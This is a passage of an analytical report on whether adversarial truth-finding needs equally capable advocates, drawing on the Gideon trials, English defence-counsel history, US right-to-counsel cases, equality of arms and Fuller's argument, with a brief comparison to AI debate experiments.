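# Does adversarial truth-finding need equally capable advocates on both sides?

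## What a contest between advocates is, and what it means for them to be equal

In the courts of the United States, England and other common-law countries (those whose law descends from English law), the parties to a dispute do most of the investigating. Each side looks for evidence, brings witnesses and argues for its own conclusion, usually through a lawyer. A judge or jury that took no part in the search then decides between them. Lawyers call this adversarial procedure. Its defenders say it is a good way to reach the truth, and they usually have in mind a contest between two competent advocates.

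Clarence Earl Gideon had no advocate at his trial. On 3 June 1961 somebody broke into a poolroom near Panama City, Florida, and took the coins from the jukebox and the cigarette machine. Police arrested Gideon later that morning with $25.28 on him, all in change. He was fifty, unemployed, and had spent about eighteen years in prison. He asked the trial judge for a lawyer. The judge refused because he believed Florida law let him appoint one only in capital cases, so Gideon conducted his own defence against an experienced prosecutor, William Harris.

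*The Gideon Trials* (Jacob, 2014) goes through the transcript, which makes painful reading. The main witness, Henry Cook, had told the jury that he looked through the front window and recognised Gideon inside. When Gideon asked whether it had been dark, Cook replied that it was dark enough that he had to put his head up to the glass, "but I seen you." Gideon then called his own witnesses, nearly all of whom helped the prosecution. He did not know that Florida then allowed drunkenness as a defence to the kind of crime he was charged with. He did get to address the jury, and spoke for about eleven minutes, two more than Harris. The jury convicted him quickly, and the judge gave him the maximum sentence of five years.

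Two years later, Gideon stood trial again after the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963) that he should have had a lawyer. The judge, lead prosecutor and chief witness were the same, but this time he had a skilled local defence lawyer, Fred Turner. The jury acquitted Gideon in less than an hour.

Gideon was probably guilty, so his acquittal at the second trial is weak evidence that the contest works only with a capable advocate on each side. After the first trial he told a probation officer that he had taken the things, though he claimed to have found the back door open. Jacob, who had argued Florida's side in the Supreme Court and later became a friend of Turner's, writes in a footnote that Gideon committed the crime "without doubt" and in his conclusion that it is "quite likely". If Jacob is right, Gideon was correctly convicted in the lopsided trial and then acquitted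 in the better-matched one.

One burglary case can't settle the general question, and the two trials also differed in other ways. The juries were different, and according to the encyclopedia entry *Gideon v. Wainwright 1963*, two more prosecutors joined Harris for the retrial, though Jacob says Harris still did almost all the work. But the case helps distinguish two questions that people often confuse: whether a judge needs equally capable advocates to find the truth, and whether a defendant has a claim to a capable advocate whether or not that helps the judge find it.

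### Contest and inquiry

In 1991 the Supreme Court defined an adversarial system as one in which the judge does not investigate, but decides on the facts and arguments that the parties bring (Sklansky 2009, *Anti-Inquisitorialism*). In inquisitorial procedure, an official who represents neither party directs the inquiry. Damaška's encyclopedia entry *Adversary System* (updated 2018) describes adversarial procedure as a regulated contest and inquisitorial procedure as an official investigation, and traces some practical differences to that distinction. A contest needs a separate case from each side, prepared before trial, while an official inquiry needs only one file. A guilty plea leaves nothing to contest, but an official inquiry can go on whatever the defendant pleads. Most American criminal cases end in a negotiated plea, without a contested trial.

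"Adversarial" and "inquisitorial" describe procedures better than they describe countries. American police investigations are inquisitorial by the Court's own definition. Sklansky notes that most judges and scholars in continental Europe call their present systems "mixed" because those systems adopted public trials, oral proof and protections against forced self-incrimination, many of them in the nineteenth century.

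In a contest, the judge is whoever decides after hearing the advocates. In court this is a professional judge or a jury, and in the experiments with AI it is a human rater or another model. Each advocate argues for one answer. Their main tool against each other is cross-examination, in which a lawyer questions a witness called by the other side. At the second trial, the prosecution brought out that Gideon had told his taxi driver to deny having seen him, which suggested guilt. Turner then got the driver to add that Gideon had said the same thing on earlier rides, and that the driver thought it was because of Gideon's troubles with his wife. A judge who heard only the first part of this testimony would have drawn a worse inference than one who heard both.

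The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence leaves the matter undecided. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so the two advocates have different jobs. Harris, the prosecutor, had to establish that Gideon broke in, but Turner, the defence lawyer, did not have to establish who did. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Cronic* (1984) that even a defence lawyer with no theory of the case to offer must hold the prosecution to its burden.

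A passive judge faces a problem when one side is plainly failing. On the older view, Damaška writes, he should not intervene. A later school wants him to correct the competition between the parties, much as a government corrects a failing market, but its critics worry that the parties will then try less hard. Others would keep the judge passive and replace the weak advocate. Gideon's trial judge, Robert McCrary, thought that having the judge help had worked well enough. He told a reporter twenty-five years later that defendants without lawyers "kind of had the judge for their lawyer". The transcript of Gideon's first trial is hard to reconcile with that account. McCrary put a few questions to the jurors on Gideon's behalf, but he cut Gideon off when Gideon began asking whether the owner ever left the poolroom open, which bore on a possible defence. He also never instructed the jury on drunkenness.

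### Skill, resources and information

Lawyers speak of "equality of arms" between prosecution and defence, which covers skill, resources (money, time and investigators) and access to the information the other side has. A less skilled advocate might ask a question that helps his opponent, or miss a defence that the law allows. In this report, a gap between advocates can be a difference in any of the three.

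One side need not have every advantage. The state usually has far greater resources and powers of investigation than a defendant, and a defendant in jail before trial can hardly look for witnesses. Yet the defence was better informed at Gideon's retrial. His lawyer, Turner, had less than a month to prepare and received no fee. He interviewed the old witnesses and picked pears with the mother of Cook, the prosecution's chief witness, to learn more about her son. Turner had grown up locally and knew people on the jury. Three of the six jurors were gamblers, which suited a defence that explained Gideon's coins as gambling money. The prosecutors did not know about Cook's juvenile record. They also failed to call Irene Rhodes, a neighbour who had testified at the first trial that she saw Gideon come out of the alley behind the poolroom.

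Cronic's trial is a better example of a contest in which one side had almost every advantage. He faced mail-fraud charges over cheques worth more than $9.4 million that passed between banks in Florida and Oklahoma. The government had investigated for over four and a half years and reviewed thousands of documents. When Cronic's own lawyer withdrew, the court appointed a young real-estate lawyer who had never taken part in a jury trial, and gave him 25 days to prepare. The new lawyer put on no defence, but through cross-examination he established that the company at the centre of the scheme was a working business and that no document showed Cronic in control of it. The jury convicted Cronic on 11 of 13 counts, and he received 25 years.

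The U.S. Supreme Court refused to infer from those circumstances alone that Cronic had lacked effective counsel, and said he would have to point to specific errors. It quoted a lower-court judge, Charles Wyzanski, who had written that nobody expects the two sides of a criminal trial to have "a near match in skills", though neither should it be "a sacrifice of unarmed prisoners to gladiators". The Court was therefore asking for a minimum standard. Parity is a much stronger demand, because two lawyers can both meet a minimum standard and still differ greatly in skill. Much of the disagreement about whether adversarial truth-finding needs equal advocates arises because some people mean a minimum standard and others mean parity.

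Money affects both. According to a teaching page from Louisiana State University's law school, high-profile cases are the only ones in which the state pays appointed lawyers enough to prepare as a wealthy defendant's lawyers would.

### The better case and the better advocate

Two advocates can be equally capable without winning equally often. Suppose nine in ten defendants who go to trial are guilty, and the evidence shows it when properly presented. Equally matched lawyers should then produce convictions in about nine trials out of ten, and a conviction rate near one half would mean that many guilty defendants were being acquitted. For the same reason, a lawyer's record of wins does not show how good he is, because he may have had stronger cases.

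One way to tell whether the stronger case or the stronger advocate is winning is to imagine running the trial again with the lawyers on opposite sides. The stronger case is winning if the same side wins again, and the stronger advocate is winning if the same lawyer does.

An advocate's skill adds weight to their side, but it also determines what evidence there is, so equal skill on both sides does not simply cancel out and leave the judge with the bare evidence. Two equally poor advocates may both miss the decisive fact. The same skill that uncovers a fact can also create a false impression, as Turner's handling of Cook shows.

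Some of Turner's challenge to Cook's testimony was useful. He brought out that signs and paint covered much of the poolroom window, and he called a grocer who recalled Cook saying, soon after the break-in, only that the man "looked like" Gideon. But the most damaging questioning was about Cook's past. Turner asked whether he had ever been convicted of a felony, and Cook answered that he had once stolen a car and got probation. Cook had answered no to the same question at the first trial, and Turner made sure the jury heard that he had contradicted his own sworn testimony. A juvenile court had dealt with the car theft, and a juvenile offence is not a felony, so Cook's answer at the first trial had been correct. Turner apparently did not know this, and Harris worked it out late. When Harris finally asked the question that would have cleared the matter up, the judge sustained Turner's objection.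 The encyclopedia entry *Gideon v. Wainwright 1963* still reports that Cook admitted withholding details of his criminal record.

### The judge who knows less

Harris's slowness mattered because the jurors could not correct the error themselves and depended on one lawyer to catch the other's mistakes. That dependence comes from a different inequality, the gap between advocates and judge, which is how much more the advocates know or can do than whoever decides. The less a judge can check claims for himself, the more he relies on each advocate to challenge the other's false ones, so one would expect a gap between advocates to do most harm where the gap between advocates and judge is wide.

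Matching the advocates does not narrow that second gap. LSU Law calls complex scientific and statistical disputes the adversarial system's greatest weakness, because a judge and jury who know nothing about the subject cannot evaluate the evidence. They may be just as unable to evaluate it when each side hires an equally good expert.

Some researchers propose supervising AI systems with the same arrangement. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge less capable or less informed than they are. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes the two debaters as "equally-capable". As stated there, the proposal assumes there is no gap between the debaters and treats the gap between them and the judge as the problem to solve.

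### What counts as success

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of the judge's decisions that match the truth, whichever side wins. Applying it to Gideon's case is harder than it looks, because the truth in question is partly legal. If Gideon broke in but was too drunk to form the intent to steal, a verdict of not guilty as charged would have been correct under Florida law at the time, but the reason would have conflicted with Turner's story that Gideon had never been inside.

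Accuracy also treats all errors alike, and criminal courts do not. Damaška points out that high barriers to conviction protect the innocent and let more of the guilty escape, so that they can lower the accuracy of verdicts as a whole. Some invented figures show how. Take 100 defendants, 80 guilty and 20 innocent:

| | Guilty acquitted | Innocent convicted | Accuracy | Cost if a false conviction counts as ten false acquittals |
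|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower barrier | 4 | 4 | 92% | 44 |
| Higher barrier | 16 | 1 | 83% | 26 |

Anyone who believes it is better for ten guilty men to go free than for one innocent man to suffer will prefer the higher barrier to conviction, even knowing that it leads to more wrong verdicts. So a finding that defence lawyers lower the conviction rate, or even accuracy, does not by itself show that they make trials worse.

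A judge is well calibrated if, among the cases where he is 80% sure, he is right about 80% of the time. Courts rarely measure this because verdicts come without percentages, but experimenters can ask judges for one. Michael and colleagues scored their judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each further round of argument they requested. Before that deduction, a judge who is 90% sure scores about −0.15 if he is right and −3.3 if he is wrong, while a judge who says 50% scores −1. Under this rule, a judge does best on average by reporting what he believes. The score is a useful check on advocacy because a persuasive speaker can make a judge more confident without making him right more often.

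None of these measures covers the second question that Gideon's trials raised. When the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him, it said that a defendant too poor to hire a lawyer "cannot be assured a fair trial". It pointed out that governments hire lawyers to prosecute and that nearly everyone with the money hires one to defend. That argument applies equally to guilty and innocent defendants. The Court has also given a reason based on truth. In *Cronic*, it quoted its earlier warning that an innocent man without counsel may be convicted because he does not know how to establish his innocence. The two reasons can require different remedies. If only truth mattered, a more active judge might replace the second lawyer, provided the verdicts were as accurate. But that would not answer a defendant's objection that the state has an advocate and he has none.

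## Defence lawyers in the criminal trial, 1696 to 2026

Before the eighteenth century, English law barred anyone accused of felony, which covered murder, rape, robbery and nearly all theft, from having a lawyer speak for him in court except on a point of law. The prosecution usually had no lawyer either. *Scales of Justice* (Beattie, 1991) describes a short trial in which the victim acted as prosecutor and could hire a barrister but rarely did, so the judge was generally the only participant with legal training.

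### The trial without lawyers

William Hawkins gave the best-known defence of the rule in a 1721 treatise on criminal law. "It requires no manner of Skill", he wrote, "to make a plain and Honest Defence". He expected an innocent man's simplicity to move jurors more than a paid speaker's eloquence. He also thought the speech, gestures and manner of the guilty might give them away, and that a lawyer speaking in their place would hide those signs from the jury.

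Hawkins was making a claim about accuracy, and part of it is reasonable. A trial loses evidence when the person who knows most about the events says nothing. But innocent people can be nervous and inarticulate, and an honest defence may depend on evidence the accused cannot get from jail, such as the testimony of a witness in another town.

Judges also held that the court was counsel for the prisoner. Edward Coke, the leading English judge of the early seventeenth century, meant that the court should ensure nobody pressed anything against the prisoner contrary to law. The judge did not do the rest of a defence lawyer's work, such as looking for the prisoner's witnesses or planning cross-examination, and he still had to sum up the case impartially at the end. Robert McCrary relied on a late version of this doctrine when he said that defendants in his Florida courtroom had the judge for their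 lawyer.

Jurors in the old trial provided a safeguard that has since disappeared. Lemmings (2005), in *Criminal trial procedure in eighteenth-century England*, finds that jurors at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, questioned witnesses and even contributed what they knew themselves. In October 1732 an apothecary named George Young accused two men of highway robbery, and a witness vouched for Young's honesty. A juror interrupted with an account of his own dealings with Young, which suggested that neither Young nor the witness could be trusted. The judge let him speak and the jury acquitted, whereas a modern jury would depend on a defence lawyer to uncover this information.

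Lemmings thinks trials without lawyers seemed fair to many people at the time, partly because so many defendants had little to say in their defence. Most had been caught more or less in the act or found with the stolen goods. Nobody can now measure how accurate the verdicts were. We know roughly when judges stopped trusting this arrangement, which was after prosecutions were no longer run by amateurs.

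### Lawyers for the prosecution, then for the defence

Treason was the first exception. The Crown always used lawyers to prosecute treason, so defendants had to face professionals without counsel of their own. Around 1680, perjured testimony about an invented Catholic plot had led to the execution of innocent men, and members of Parliament had reason to fear the same fate. The Treason Trials Act of 1696 gave defendants full representation by counsel, and its preamble referred to "just and equal Means" of defence. The Act did not extend this right to people accused of ordinary felonies.

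In the 1730s, judges began to let counsel examine and cross-examine witnesses on behalf of felony defendants, according to Langbein's *The Prosecutorial Origins of Defence Counsel in the Eighteenth Century* (1999). By then the Treasury, the Mint, the Post Office and the Bank of England each had an officer who investigated and prosecuted offences, and these officers increasingly hired barristers. The evidence had also become less reliable. The government paid £40 or more for the conviction of a highway robber, which supported a trade of thief-takers, private operators who caught suspects for the reward. Some invented evidence and coached witnesses. Magistrates trying to break up gangs also let accomplices escape prosecution in return for testimony, which gave those witnesses a strong reason to accuse somebody.

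Langbein infers that judges admitted defence counsel to restore balance because they saw that prosecutions had become too strong for an unaided prisoner to test. Lemmings accepts the account but calls this part conjecture. The timing fits well, at least in England. Larson (2023) argues in *The Origins of Adversary Criminal Trial in America* that American jurisdictions, including Pennsylvania, had already begun to allow defence counsel in the first decades of the eighteenth century, some by statute and some by judicial practice.

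The English judges let defence counsel question witnesses and argue law. They kept the part of the old rule that barred counsel from addressing the jury or telling it the defendant's story, so the accused still had to speak for himself.

At first, few defendants had even this much help. Historians count lawyers in the *Proceedings*, the printed reports of Old Bailey trials, but disagree about how. Beattie counts mainly trials in which the report names counsel. Stephan Landsman, another legal historian, more readily infers that a lawyer was present and leaves out trials whose reports give very little detail.

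| Year and historian | Trials with prosecution counsel | Trials with defence counsel |
|---|---|---|
| 1782, Beattie | 7.2% | 12.8% |
| 1782, Landsman | 5.7% | 26.1% |
| 1830, Beattie | 8% | 26% |
| 1840, Beattie | 4.3% | 25.3% |

Beattie's figure for defence counsel reached 37 per cent in 1795. Shoemaker (2012) explains in *Representing the Adversary Criminal Trial* that all these numbers are probably too low for the earlier years, because the reporters often left lawyers out. In one trial from the 1770s, the only sign of a lawyer is a witness's remark that the prisoner had stood about as far away "as the counsel is from me". A new publisher took over the *Proceedings* in September 1782 and reported counsel much more fully, so part of the apparent surge in the 1780s may result from the change in reporting.

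Even so, most of the English trials in these figures had no lawyer on either side. Where a lawyer did appear, he was more likely to be acting for the defence, by about six to one in 1840. If judges admitted counsel to restore a balance, the result was never a system in which both sides regularly had lawyers.

### What the lawyers did to the trial

Cross-examination was good at exposing unreliable prosecution evidence, which had worried the judges. When John Benfield and William Turley stood trial for coining in January 1780, their lawyer reminded a police witness that he would get part of the reward if they were convicted. A jury that knew this could discount his testimony. In 1754 defence counsel damaged a robbed man's evidence so badly that the judge stopped the case against Elizabeth Woodcock before she had to present a defence.

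That second kind of success changed the purpose of a trial, because the defendant no longer needed to explain anything if the prosecution's case could fail by itself. Lemmings gives the example of William Hayward, a coachman whose former employer accused him of stealing a chariot harness. His barrister, William Garrow, used the prosecution's own witnesses to suggest that Hayward had taken the harness in place of unpaid wages. Garrow then announced that he would call no witnesses and that he advised Hayward to say nothing, and the judge directed an acquittal. Langbein (1994), in *The Historical Origins of the Privilege Against Self-Incrimination at Common Law*, credits defence counsel with creating the right to silence in this way. As Hawkins had feared, the jury no longer heard from the accused, but the prosecution now had to prove its case, which protected innocent people who made poor witnesses.

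Parliament removed the remaining restrictions with the Prisoners' Counsel Act of 1836, which let counsel make a full defence and address the jury. Opponents had argued through the 1820s that the judge already acted as the prisoner's counsel. Stephen Lushington, a lawyer and member of Parliament, defended counsel's speech to the jury as an aid to accuracy, telling the Commons in 1824 that the question was how to make acquittal of the innocent and conviction of the guilty most certain. The share of Old Bailey defendants with counsel was nevertheless about the same in 1840 as in 1830. Beattie picked those two years at random, so they prove little, but an obvious explanation is that the Act gave defendants no money to pay for a lawyer.

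Langbein (2003), in *The Origins of Adversary Criminal Trial*, regards the whole development as a mistake. He argues that adversarial procedure favours whoever can pay for skilled lawyers and investigators (the "wealth effect") and rewards lawyers for concealing or distorting the truth when it would hurt their clients (the "combat effect"). Turner's discrediting of Cook over a supposed felony that was not one is an example of the combat effect. Langbein thinks people tolerated this in the eighteenth century because so many crimes carried the death penalty that more accurate trials would have meant more hangings. He would have preferred the English to follow continental countries and make a public official responsible for investigating both sides of a case.

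Matching the lawyers would reduce the wealth effect but not the combat effect, because two excellent lawyers may each hide something. In *Lawyers and Truth-Telling*, Alschuler (2003) compares Langbein's remedy of giving judges more of the work of finding the truth with Judge Marvin Frankel's proposal to make lawyers more truthful. He finds Langbein's more promising, since lawyers are paid to win and believe they have a duty to their clients to do so. Still, the English judges of the 1730s had no staff of neutral investigators, and thief-takers had sent innocent people to the gallows under their supervision. The judges could admit counsel as a remedy without waiting for Parliament to create a new public office.

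### The American right to a lawyer

In the United States, the argument moved from whether defendants could have a lawyer to whether the state had to provide one. In March 1931, police in Alabama arrested nine Black youths on a charge of raping two white women on a train, and their trials in Scottsboro began twelve days later. The judge had appointed the whole local bar to help them, so in practice no particular lawyer prepared a defence. Eight of them were sentenced to death. In *Powell v. Alabama* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the convictions before it. The Court directly contradicted Hawkins, saying that even an intelligent layman lacks the skill to prepare his defence, though he may have a perfect one.

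The Scottsboro defendants were innocent, so their case is better evidence than Gideon's that lack of a lawyer produces false convictions. It also shows the limits of what a lawyer can do. At the retrials, all-white juries convicted even though the defendants had Samuel Leibowitz, one of the best criminal lawyers in the country, and one of the two accusers testified that there had been no rape.

*Powell* dealt with capital defendants who plainly could not defend themselves. Ten years later, in *Betts v. Brady*, the Court upheld the robbery conviction of Smith Betts, an unemployed Maryland farm hand who had asked for a lawyer and been refused. The majority thought the issue at his trial was simple enough for a forty-three-year-old man of ordinary intelligence to handle, which was close to Hawkins's view. *Gideon* overruled *Betts* in 1963 and required states to provide a lawyer to any felony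 defendant who could not afford one, however simple the case looked.

It was another twenty-one years before the Court said how good the lawyer had to be. In *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), it held that a defendant who wants his conviction overturned because of his lawyer must show two things:

1. The lawyer's performance fell below an objective standard of reasonableness.
2. There is a reasonable probability that, without the lawyer's errors, the result would have been different.

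The Court defined a reasonable probability as one sufficient to undermine confidence in the outcome, which can be less than an even chance. It also told judges to presume that a lawyer's choices were reasonable.

*Strickland* sets a minimum of competence for defence lawyers and does not require parity with the prosecutor, whose ability is not part of the test. A defendant whose barely adequate lawyer faced a prosecutor who was the best in the state and had three investigators cannot win on appeal by pointing to the mismatch. He has to identify something his own lawyer did that no reasonable lawyer would have done, and then show that it mattered.

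The second part of the test links the right to counsel to the accuracy of the verdict. If the evidence of guilt is overwhelming, a terrible lawyer probably made no difference and the conviction stands. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that an appeal court judges the strength of the evidence from the trial record, which may contain nothing in the defendant's favour because the lawyer was incompetent. He also thought that a plainly guilty defendant still had a right to a fair procedure. And he asked whether the "reasonably competent" lawyer of the test was one whom a paying client would hire or one whom a court would appoint.

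His first objection is hard to answer, because a lawyer who fails to look for an alibi witness leaves no trace of that witness. The defendant must find her himself after the trial, usually from prison and often without an appointed lawyer.

*The Historical Case for Abandoning Strickland* objects that courts have used the *Strickland* test to uphold convictions where the defence lawyer slept through parts of the trial or said nothing at all. But in 2001 a federal appeals court ordered a new trial or release for Calvin Burdine, a prisoner on death row in Texas, because his lawyer had repeatedly fallen asleep. The court relied on *Cronic*, the case of the inexperienced real-estate lawyer, which the Supreme Court decided on the same day as *Strickland*.

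*Cronic* lists situations so bad that the defendant need not prove any effect on the verdict. The main ones are having no lawyer at a critical stage, having a lawyer who entirely fails to test the prosecution's evidence, and a trial like the one at Scottsboro, where hardly any lawyer could have provided an effective defence. Cronic's own case did not qualify, but the appeals court reconsidered it, found specific errors by his young, inexperienced lawyer, and overturned the conviction in 1988.

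Death penalty cases show how low a minimum standard of representation can be in practice. Bright (1994) argues in *Counsel for the Poor* that arbitrary death sentences frequently result from bad lawyering, because courts cannot identify who most deserves the punishment when defendants lack competent representation. The quality of the lawyer, as well as the severity of the crime, can therefore determine who is sentenced to death.

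In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the Supreme Court extended this minimum from lawyers to expert help. Glen Burton Ake was tried for killing a couple, and insanity was his only defence. No expert had assessed his sanity at the time of the killings, and the state refused to pay for one. The Court held that when a defendant's sanity is likely to be a significant factor at trial, the state must give him access to a competent psychiatrist who can help prepare the defence. It reasoned that jurors need to hear from experts on both sides to reach an accurate verdict about mental illness. This comes close to an argument for matched advocates, but the Court also said a state need not buy a poor defendant everything a rich one might buy.

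### What the prosecution has to hand over

A skilled and well-paid defence lawyer may still lose because the prosecution knows something he does not. The police reach witnesses first and have powers that no defence investigator has. Funding the defence does not fully make up for that, but disclosure of the prosecution's evidence can.

*Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to hand over evidence that favours the defendant and could affect the outcome. John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery but said his companion had killed the victim. The prosecution had a statement in which the companion admitted the killing, but Brady's lawyer learned of it only after Brady had been sentenced to death.

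William Brennan, who sat on the Supreme Court when it decided *Brady*, points out in his lecture *The Criminal Prosecution* (1990) that the prosecution's duty to disclose under that case covers only evidence that helps the defendant, and that the prosecutor initially decides what that is. A prosecutor convinced of a man's guilt is unlikely to search the file for arguments in his favour as hard as a defence lawyer would. The defendant has no constitutional right to search the file himself. Most of what he receives comes under ordinary procedural rules, and in federal cases a statute lets the government withhold a witness's earlier statements until the witness has testified.

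Prosecutors often show the defence more evidence than they have to, but Brennan explains why this improves accuracy less than one might hope. A prosecutor with strong evidence discloses it because the defendant will probably plead guilty after seeing it. A prosecutor with weak evidence has no such reason, so voluntary disclosure is least likely in the cases where an innocent defendant would need it most.

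There are serious arguments against showing the defence the prosecution's evidence before trial. In 1953 the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to give a defendant a copy of his own confession. Its chief justice, Arthur Vanderbilt, argued that a criminal who knows the whole case against him can arrange perjury to fit it, and can bribe or frighten the witnesses. He also thought disclosure was one-sided, since a defendant may stay silent and then surprise the prosecution at trial. Brennan answers that England had long allowed broad disclosure without any visible harm. Vanderbilt had already replied that the English were more law-abiding. Where witnesses face real danger, a judge can restrict what the defence sees, which seems better than withholding evidence from every defendant. The rules have also become somewhat less one-sided, because a defendant who plans to rely on an alibi must now usually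 give notice of it.

### Equality of arms

European human rights law requires a comparison of the two sides, which *Strickland* does not. Under the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights, each side must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case under conditions that do not put it at a substantial disadvantage to its opponent. The European Court of Human Rights calls this equality of arms.

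The most famous example is a civil case, in which McDonald's sued Helen Steel and David Morris for libel. They had campaigned with a small London group that handed out leaflets attacking the company. England gave no legal aid for libel, and Steel and Morris had hardly any money, so they defended themselves against a team of specialist lawyers with occasional help from volunteers. The trial lasted 313 court days. They lost on most points and owed McDonald's £40,000 after an appeal.

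In *Steel and Morris v United Kingdom* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights found that the trial had been unfair. The British government had pointed out that the judges gave Steel and Morris a great deal of help and latitude. The Court replied that neither this nor the volunteers' help was a substitute for sustained representation by an experienced lawyer who knew the case. The doctrine that a judge can act as the defendant's counsel had therefore failed again, even with a conscientious judge and two able, determined defendants.

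The Court said that a state need not use public money to secure total equality between the parties, and it gave weight to the stakes and complexity of the case. It did not find that the English judge had reached the wrong result. Steel and Morris had proved some of the leaflet's claims, including those about advertising to children and cruelty to animals. They won in Strasbourg on fairness, without having to show that a lawyer would have changed the verdict, whereas a defendant relying on *Strickland* would have had to show at least a reasonable probability of a different verdict.

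### Should money buy a better lawyer?

Both courts let the richer side spend as much as it likes. Agmon (2021), in *Undercutting Justice*, argues that this is inconsistent with the usual reasons for having adversarial procedure. One familiar account (the next section discusses Lon Fuller's version) holds that two partisan cases give the judge the best view of the truth because their biases cancel out. According to Agmon, this assumes that each side presents its case well and that the two presentations are of similar quality, since otherwise the richer side's bias remains.

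Agmon compares different pairs of opponents to separate two assumptions, that the parties are equally represented and that each is represented well enough. When a rich party faces a poor one, both assumptions fail. When two poor parties face each other, they are equally but poorly represented, and he compares the result to a coin toss. Neither party is treated unfairly relative to the other, but there is still no reason to expect the right answer. Agmon concludes that an adversarial system needs both equality and a sufficient level of representation, or at least an equal opportunity for both.

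Agmon proposes guaranteeing each party a minimum level of legal resources, set separately for each type of case, and stopping a richer party from spending more than its opponent can. Two rich parties could still spend freely against each other. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer had earlier suggested limiting the rich party's spending in some civil cases without guaranteeing a minimum, which would sometimes leave both sides with inadequate lawyers. In 2019, the legal philosopher Frederick Wilmot-Smith argued more broadly that justice should come before the market in distributing legal resources.

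The usual objection to levelling down is that it makes one person worse off and nobody better off. Agmon replies that this is false in a courtroom, because one side's advantage is the other's disadvantage. A second objection is that some people spend more because they care more. Agmon doubts that how much a party cares should affect who wins, and thinks most differences in spending reflect ability to pay.

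His reply to the first objection is right about winning but less convincing about accuracy. Suppose a wealthy manufacturer is in the right but can prove it only with expensive laboratory tests. A spending limit that prevents the tests improves its opponent's chances and deprives the judge of the decisive fact. This seems to me the best argument against the proposal, but it applies only to the limit, because raising the weaker side to a decent standard adds information. One could set the guaranteed minimum high enough to cover the tests, but somebody would have to know before trial which evidence would matter.

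Wertheimer thought criminal defendants should be free to buy the best defence they can, since criminal procedure already favours them in order to protect the innocent. Agmon answers that the burden of proof provides that protection, and that if justice required unlimited spending, poor defendants would be entitled to it too, which no state could afford. This is a fair point about equality between defendants, but it is a weaker reason for making a rich innocent defendant stop looking for evidence when he could still pay to find some.

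Agmon does not settle how much his scheme would cost or whether rich litigants would avoid it by using private arbitration. He accepts that an adversarial system that cannot meet his conditions might still be the best available. His argument assumes that better lawyers win more often. Later sections discuss field studies that test this assumption.

### When there is no lawyer to appoint

Recent shortages of defence lawyers in the United States have left some defendants with no lawyer at all, and parity with the prosecution is a distant prospect. In Massachusetts, private lawyers paid by the hour handle most cases in which the defendant cannot afford counsel. In late May 2025, many of them stopped taking new cases to protest their rate of $65 an hour in the lower courts. Defendants were soon being held in jail without a lawyer.

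In July 2025 a justice of the state's highest court activated an emergency procedure that the court had devised during an earlier shortage in 2004. In the two counties around Boston and Cambridge, judges had to release anyone held for more than seven days without a lawyer and dismiss charges against anyone who had gone 45 days without one. Within weeks a Boston judge had dismissed more than a hundred cases. The legislature then agreed to raise the hourly rate by $20 over two years and to pay for more public defenders, who are salaried state lawyers.

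Oregon's shortage has lasted longer. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld an order to release defendants from jail if the state had not found them lawyers within seven days of their first appearance in court. Thousands of people facing charges still had no lawyer in 2025. In February 2026, in *State v. Roberts*, the Oregon Supreme Court held that judges must dismiss a case once the defendant has gone without a lawyer for 60 days on a misdemeanour charge or 90 days on a felony charge. Prosecutors may bring the charges again.

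These courts treat a missing lawyer very differently from a weak one. A Massachusetts defendant with no lawyer could have his case dismissed after 45 days without showing that he was innocent or that a lawyer would have helped. If he had been given an overworked lawyer who never visited him, the case would have gone ahead, and he would have had to meet both parts of the *Strickland* test to overturn a conviction.

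## The argument for opposed partisans and its laboratory tests, 1949 to 2020s

The courts in Massachusetts and Oregon distinguished between having a lawyer and having none. Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, gave a reason to think this distinction matters to truth as well as to fairness. He argued that a person who investigates alone makes up his mind too soon, and that opposed advocates can prevent this. In 1958 a joint conference of the American Bar Association and the Association of American Law Schools adopted the argument, and Fuller also made it in an essay, "The Adversary System". The legal ethicist Monroe Freedman quotes the central passage in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (1998) and thinks the great majority of American lawyers and judges agree with it.

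### Fuller's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who investigates a case needs a tentative theory early on, because without one he cannot tell which testimony is relevant.
2. The theory sticks, and he then pays less attention to whatever contradicts it. Fuller stressed that this need not come from laziness or prejudice.
3. Two advocates committed to opposite conclusions keep the question open, because each goes on pressing the evidence that the other's theory leaves out.
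4. The judge, who did not need a theory of his own to direct the inquiry, can hear the whole case before he settles on one.

The first two steps describe a person working alone. The remedy requires somebody else to argue against whichever theory is taking hold. One advocate might be enough if everybody knew which way the judge would lean, but usually nobody knows, so Fuller wants an advocate on each side.

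None of this requires the advocates to be equal. A lawyer of moderate ability can keep the judge from deciding too early, but only if he can produce the contrary evidence while the judge is still open to it. At Gideon's first trial, his own witnesses mostly helped the prosecution, so the jury had only one worked-out theory to fit the evidence into. When one advocate is that weak, the other's story becomes the judge's early theory, which is the problem Fuller described.

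The version of the argument that Agmon criticises, in which two partisan biases cancel out, depends more on equally capable advocates than Fuller's does. Fuller's version can hold even if one advocate is moderately more capable than the other, which makes it more plausible for real courtrooms.

Some evidence for the first two steps comes from continental Europe. Bostjan Zupančič, who clerked for investigating magistrates in Ljubljana, then part of Yugoslavia, wrote that a magistrate typically opened a file containing only a police report and the prosecutor's request for an investigation. The magistrate then set out to verify that the suspect was guilty. Zupančič thought bias towards the prosecution was certain under those conditions. In 1977 Abraham Goldstein and Martin Marcus reported that examining magistrates in France, Italy and Germany also left most of the investigating to the police,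 and that trial judges relied heavily on the resulting file.

Goldstein and Marcus also found "genuine probing trials" in the few cases where the defence lawyer took an active part. Freedman concludes that partisans turn up more relevant material than a judge working alone. The evidence is half a century old, and defence lawyers may have become active mainly in the cases where there was something to find. In those trials, a single active advocate was also testing an official file against an official with far greater resources, so they don't show the value of a contest between equals.

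### The objection that partisans hide things

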